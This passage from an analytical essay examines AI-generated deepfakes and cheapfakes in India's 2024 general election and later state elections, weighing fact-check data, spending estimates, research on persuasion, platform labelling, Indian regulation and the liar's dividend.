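Translation was among the least controversial uses of AI. The BJP used Bhashini, a government-created translation tool, to add voiceovers in eight other languages to Modi's Hindi speeches, according to Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (2024).

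Parties also used AI to recreate dead leaders. M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, appeared by video at his party's youth conference in January 2024. A month later, the party of his late rival J. Jayalalithaa posted a clip of her cloned voice. In Kanyakumari, Congress politician Vijay Vasanth's team released a video in which his father, who had died of Covid, mentions his own death and asks people to vote for his son.

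Videos like these fit the scheme poorly because anyone who knows the speaker is dead can tell that the speech is artificial, and a dead person cannot authorise it. WIRED reported that a company that made calls in Jayalalithaa's voice had permission from her party but not from her family.

Congress and the BJP satirised each other. Congress put Modi's face on the singer of a song called "Chor" ("Thief"), cloned Modi's voice and changed the lyrics to mock his closeness to the industrialist Gautam Adani. The BJP replied with Gandhi's face on an ally's body, apparently addressing Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal, who had broken with the Congress-led alliance.

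People could get into trouble for sharing AI videos even when the AI was obvious. When an AI video of Banerjee dancing circulated in May, the Kolkata police threatened people who shared it, Waghre writes. Modi reposted a similar video of himself and called it a "delight". Nisos counted over 18.6 million views for that post.

The film-star clips were meant to deceive. Someone replaced Ranveer Singh's praise of Modi in a real video with a cloned voice that attacked Modi over unemployment and inflation and urged people to vote for Congress, according to the free-expression group Index on Censorship. The Aamir Khan clip mocked the BJP. Digital Narratives' *Artificial intelligence has a starring role in India's 18th general elections* estimates that the clips had millions of views before both actors went to the police, well above the Reuters figure.

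The fake call between Swati Maliwal and Dhruv Rathee exploited an ongoing dispute. Maliwal had alleged that an aide to Kejriwal assaulted her at Kejriwal's residence in May, while AAP denied it and called her a pawn of the BJP. The "leaked" call was used against Rathee, Kejriwal and Kejriwal's wife, and it spread days before Delhi voted on 25 May. Daepp and colleagues found that deepfakes mostly appeared in short periods like this one, when people were still arguing about what had happened.

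### How the election could be "awash in deepfakes"

The "awash" essay, which New Lines Magazine attributes to Vandinika Shukla and Bruce Schneier, counts authorised impersonations and AI recreations of dead politicians as deepfakes, and says that by some estimates millions of voters saw them. One of India's largest business messaging operators told WIRED that voters received more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began. Most such calls were private and authorised, so fact-checkers had little reason to write about them. Voters could therefore have encountered as much AI as the essay claims even if, as BOOM reports, AI accounted for about 5% of its election fact-checks.

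Shukla and Schneier call the authorised material "Deepfakes without the deception", which is too generous. According to iToConnect, voters came to party offices in 2023 delighted, thinking the candidate had rung them personally. Sam Gregory of Witness, a nonprofit, told WIRED that pleasing people does not excuse deceiving them.

The essay also puts party spending on authorised AI content at an estimated $50 million, a figure that New Lines Magazine, Nisos and DGAP repeat. DGAP cites Shukla and Schneier, who do not name a source. Shukla also gave no source when she used the estimate in an earlier article of her own, on 24 May. WIRED called sanctioned deepfakes a $60 million business opportunity, but that figure does not measure what parties spent.

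A much lower estimate comes from a named source, Venugopal Ganganna, chief executive of the agency Langoor. In an interview with Laha Roy (2024), in *LS Elections 2024*, he put spending at 800 million to 1 billion rupees, or roughly $10 million to $12 million. His figure covers all uses of AI, including voter research and media planning, but he gave it a month before voting ended.

The price of the calls is also a reason to be cautious about the $50 million figure. iToConnect says an AI call costs about half a rupee. At that rate, 50 million calls would cost about $300,000, so nearly all of the $50 million would have to have been spent on something else. Avatars, videos and distribution cost far more per job, but nobody has published a breakdown that adds up to the total.

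## What the finding implies for judging the risk of AI election disinformation

Several researchers took the elections of 2024, India's included, as evidence that people had exaggerated the danger of AI fakes. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, call the concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence". For India, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI fakes were a small share of the false material in the campaign.
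2. A small share of the fakes does a small share of the harm, especially if forgers could have managed without AI.
3. What held in 2024 will hold in later elections.
4. The forecasts therefore overstated the risk, and platforms and governments should tackle misinformation of every kind instead of singling out AI.

The best support for the first premise comes from WhatsApp data, which doesn't depend on what editors chose to check. *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026) draws on data, including 2.1 million images, collected from 3,547 people in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh between March and July 2024. AI models screened a random tenth of the images, and experts reviewed 3,158 that the models flagged. About 0.7% of the screened images were AI-generated, or 1.1% after correcting for those the models missed. Only 3.7% of the AI images were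 explicitly political, or roughly one in 2,500 of all images. Most of the rest were greetings, devotional pictures and similar material.

This study covered the campaign itself, unlike Garimella's earlier village study. But it measured only images, so it can't show how many voice clones fact-checkers missed.

### From a small share to a small harm

Even a small number of AI fakes could be a serious risk if a single one can decide an election. Daepp and colleagues point out that single pieces of information have suddenly reversed political fortunes before. A forged recording released on the eve of a vote would also leave fact-checkers almost no time to respond. By BOOM's campaign figures, AI fakes would have done as much total damage as other falsehoods only if each did, on average, about 20 times as much harm. That is conceivable, since a few items usually get most of the views.

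However, the fake that matters may be a cheapfake. The best-known fake of the Indian campaign, the Amit Shah clip, contained no AI. A well-timed deepfake can also fail. Newswav's *UK democracy under 'immense strain'* reports that three days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake falsely showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly won, but this is only one case, and the deepfake may still have cost her votes.

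The effect of synthetic media on votes in India is unknown. Waghre treats both its impact on the 2024 result and its power to persuade Indian voters as open questions. Simon and Altay have to argue indirectly, from the claims that mass persuasion is difficult, that the people who consume most of the misinformation seek it out, and that most voters rely on a few trusted sources with reputations to protect.

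That last point may not apply as well to India, where trusted sources spread falsehoods too. People affiliated with political parties had shared the false claim in 40 of the 159 political fact-checks Alt News published in 2025. Seven of its reports that year dealt with well-known journalists, one of whom had posted a deepfake of the Ukrainian president dancing.

A fake could also do harm without changing an election result. Indian fact-checkers and journalists told Daepp and colleagues that they worried about content that deepens religious and caste divisions and sets off violence.

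The number of AI fakes can also make the harm look larger than it is, so it is a poor measure of risk. For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items. It judged that 46 had a substantive potential to cause specific harms, such as unrest or financial loss, and that 66 had little or none. These ratings cover potential harm, not observed damage.

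### Whether AI adds anything to cheap methods

An AI fake adds to the harm only if the forger couldn't have achieved much the same thing without AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined all 78 cases WIRED had collected of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide, and found no deceptive intent in 39. Campaigning was the most common of these harmless uses, and 19 of the 22 campaigning cases seemed meant to improve the material rather than mislead anyone.

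The other 39 were deceptive, including four financial scams. For each one, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that hiring a video editor, a Photoshop expert or a voice actor instead would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In one case, an automated call used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The call played a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have done the job about as easily.

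They also argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People look for claims that fit their views and tolerate poor quality, so additional fakes mostly compete for the same audience. They note that cheapfakes outnumbered AI content seven to one in the United States and more than twenty to one in Bangladesh. BOOM's data alone can yield ratios from 4 to 1 to 58 to 1, so those two ratios can't be used to tell which country had the bigger deepfake problem. The finding that cheapfakes outnumbered AI content in both countries is more informative.

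The cost estimates hold for a single fake but not for hundreds. At $300 per clip, making one for each of the 543 Lok Sabha constituencies would cost about $163,000. At Jadoun's prices, 543 cloned voices would cost about $270. The forger would still have to distribute them, which AI does not make much cheaper.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that their demand argument may apply best where a race is close and polarised and the leading parties are equally able to reach voters. It is doubtful that the argument fits India in 2024, because the BJP's WhatsApp network was so large.

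Daepp and colleagues raise the more basic objection that AI's main advantage is efficiency rather than realism, because it helps people avoid detection, work in more languages and turn text into video. An Indian influencer told them that ChatGPT supplied more varied captions than hired writers did, which matters because fact-checkers notice when everyone in a paid campaign posts the same words. Indian creators also used AI to tailor videos to the viewer's caste and occupation. None of these posts has to contain a false statement, so most would not appear in fact-check tallies.

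Simon and Altay have a fair answer on tailoring, citing research by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, who found that political messages written by GPT-4 were persuasive but that targeted versions were not significantly more persuasive than general ones. This doesn't address captions, which are meant to make an organised campaign look like spontaneous opinion. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a real consensus in posts varied by AI than in copied ones. The case for substitution is therefore strong for forged clips of politicians but much weaker for coordinated posting.

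### What happened after 2024

BOOM reported in its review of 2024 that AI-related misinformation had "peaked" that year. The number of its fact-checks involving AI then doubled in 2025.

| BOOM fact-checks | Involving AI | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 general election | 12 | 307 | 3.9% |
| Everything else in 2024 | 96 | 984 | 9.8% |
| All of 2024 | 108 | 1,291 | 8.4% |
| All of 2025 | 219 | 1,067 | 20.5% |
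| Bihar state election, 2025 | At least 9 | 77 | At least 12% |

The election total is higher than the 258 in BOOM's campaign tally because it covers the whole year and includes nearly 50 fact-checks published well after the vote.

Even in 2024, AI was two and a half times as common in BOOM's other fact-checks as in its election fact-checks. Fake investment schemes accounted for 14 of the AI items and fake health cures for 12. Some of the investment scams used the faces and voices of politicians, including the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman. Forgers could therefore use AI to fake Indian politicians in the year of the election, but they used it at least as readily to steal money as to win votes.

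The rise in 2025 needs some interpretation because the count includes different kinds of AI content. Chowdhury (2026), in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, classed 78 of the 219 AI items as "slop", meaning mass-produced filler posted to attract clicks, such as pictures of foreign celebrities at the Maha Kumbh, a Hindu festival. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians, many of which appeared after India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025. Some showed generals and admirals making false admissions about the conflict.

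In Bihar, nine of BOOM's 77 fact-checks dealt with deepfakes of political leaders. That is about three times the AI share in the general election, although nine is a small number and BOOM may have counted other AI content separately. Chowdhury gives no AI figure for Delhi's state election the same year, but reports that 13 of 32 fact-checks involved manipulated or misleading content, including cropped videos.

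Four states and the territory of Puducherry voted in April 2026. *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a study of Assam by DAHRD, a foundation based in the Netherlands. The study found 432 AI-generated posts on Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and early April 2026, which together had over 45 million views. One Instagram account, Politooons, drew 88% of the views. Many of the posts attacked the Congress politician Gaurav Gogoi, and some appeared to show him reciting Pakistan's national anthem.

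DAHRD also described a network of 273 accounts that passed material from the pages of political leaders to party pages, friendly media and eventually WhatsApp groups. This fits the earlier evidence that reach was harder to get than content. AI posts did well in Assam once an established network could spread them. Gogoi lost his seat, but Rizwan writes that nobody can say with certainty whether the AI content contributed. The study also didn't count cheapfakes, so it doesn't show what share of the fakes were made with AI.

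Old footage continued to circulate. During the West Bengal campaign, users passed off a video of security forces in Bangladesh as one of Indian police beating people. In early November 2026, The Quint's *WebQoof Recap* (2026) listed five of the most viral falsehoods it had debunked that week. They included an old video that users presented as an opposition rally in Delhi, and deepfakes of government ministers. BOOM published its last two annual reports in January, so its total for 2026 is not yet available.

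Other countries show a similar increase. AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks, according to its comment article *What's the harm?* (2026). In the United States, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) found that AI content in candidates' own material rose between 2024 and 2025 in state legislative and US House races but stayed below 10%. Most of the candidates' material was presumably not deceptive.

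Better tools probably explain part of the Indian increase. Daepp and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI was still limited in many of India's languages, while Waghre points to rapid improvement in generation tools that year. Neither tested the tools in particular languages. Any remaining weaknesses no longer keep AI fakes at their 2024 level.

The third premise is therefore wrong about the share of fakes made with AI, though it could still be right about harm. If forgers are using AI for lies they would once have told with an old video, the AI share can rise without voters seeing more deception. BOOM's total number of fact-checks fell in 2025 while the number involving AI doubled, which is consistent with AI fakes replacing older kinds. But the total also depends on how many checks BOOM's staff can produce, so this is weak evidence.

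### Platforms and India's rules

Pratik Sinha complained that social media companies had spent their money on the wrong problem. He gave no figures, but Context found that platforms handled ordinary fakes badly. Many Facebook videos that fact-checkers had already examined carried the wrong label or none.

X had just introduced Community Notes in India. Users write the corrections, and a note appears only if contributors with different views agree on it. Karen Rebelo of BOOM said that many notes never appeared because contributors disagreed. The misleading video of Mallikarjun Kharge, in which he seemed to say that Congress would distribute Hindus' wealth to Muslims, had no note even after fact-checkers had debunked it.

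On the other hand, the attention to deepfakes may be one reason there were so few. Daepp and colleagues credit the efforts of fact-checkers and others with helping to limit hostile deepfakes. If they are right, the warnings partly worked, and moving resources elsewhere could lead to more of them. This is hard to test because there is no comparable Indian election without those efforts.

Indian regulation has since concentrated on AI. The Election Commission issued its first advisory on synthetic media in May 2024, during the voting, and told parties to remove unlawful material within three hours of being notified. In January 2025 it asked parties to label synthetic campaign content. In October 2025 it required labels to cover at least 10% of the visible area and told parties to name the creator and keep records.

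The government's rules on synthetic content took effect on 20 February 2026. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* explains that platforms must label such content, embed permanent identifiers and use automated detection. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or government notice, down from 36. The lawyer Akash Karmakar called that deadline "practically impossible" to meet.

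Compliance has been poor. The Quint found 19 AI-generated videos about the state elections between January and April 2026 that neither the users nor the platforms had labelled. Official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the DMK, which then governed Tamil Nadu, had shared several of them. Meta adds an "AI info" label when it detects certain technical markers or when the uploader discloses the use of AI, so a party that doesn't disclose it can often avoid the label. The label also doesn't show how much of the video is AI-generated.

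Even perfect compliance with the rules on synthetic content would leave a large gap. The rules don't cover unaltered footage with a false caption, such as the 2018 Bhagwat video. They may cover some edited clips, since Waghre reports that critics of the draft complained its definitions covered more than synthetic media. In 2024 the BJP posted anti-Muslim campaign videos that it had made with conventional animation, and Waghre found no evidence that the Election Commission acted against them. Two years later, the party's Assam branch posted an AI video of the state's chief minister shooting at pictures of Muslim men, then deleted it after an outcry. An AI label would have made little difference, because the video's message was harmful whether or not viewers believed the shooting was real.

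Rules aimed at people who repeatedly share falsehoods would cover both cheapfakes and deepfakes. BOOM found verified accounts spreading the false claim in 584 of its 1,291 fact-checks in 2024, or 45%. But some of the worst offenders belong to the governing party, and Waghre doubts that the Election Commission is willing or able to act impartially. Such rules would also do little about private WhatsApp groups.

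Sinha was right that platforms should have done more about ordinary fakes, but the figures for 2025 make it hard to argue that platforms should now do less about AI fakes.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as fakes

Deepfakes can also do harm indirectly, because once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss an embarrassing but genuine recording as AI-generated. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan list it among the real dangers of AI but treat it as a separate problem, so their conclusion about political misinformation doesn't cover it.

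The BJP's claim that the Dinesh Lal Yadav interview was a deepfake is an example from the 2024 campaign. A more senior official, national security adviser Ajit Doval, did the same in November 2025. After a bomb blast in Delhi, a video spread in which he said that Hindus outnumbered Muslims among the Indians working for Pakistan's intelligence agency. Doval told reporters the video was a deepfake, but Alt News traced the remark to a lecture he had given at the Australia India Institute in 2014.

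Both recordings were real, so neither case would add to a tally of AI fakes. A low number of deepfakes therefore does not show that the liar's dividend is small. The dividend depends on how common people think deepfakes are, and Chauchard and Garimella warn that the hype itself makes false denials easier. The Quint cites a Georgia Tech study in which the mere suggestion of AI could reduce trust in accurate media. By that reasoning, the exaggerated forecasts of 2024 may have done some damage. AI fakes have grown more common since then, which makes such denials even more plausible.

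No one knows how many people believed Yadav's party or Doval. Alt News could refute Doval because he had made the remark in a public lecture. A secretly recorded phone call usually has no public original, so it would be much harder to catch a politician who falsely called the recording a deepfake.
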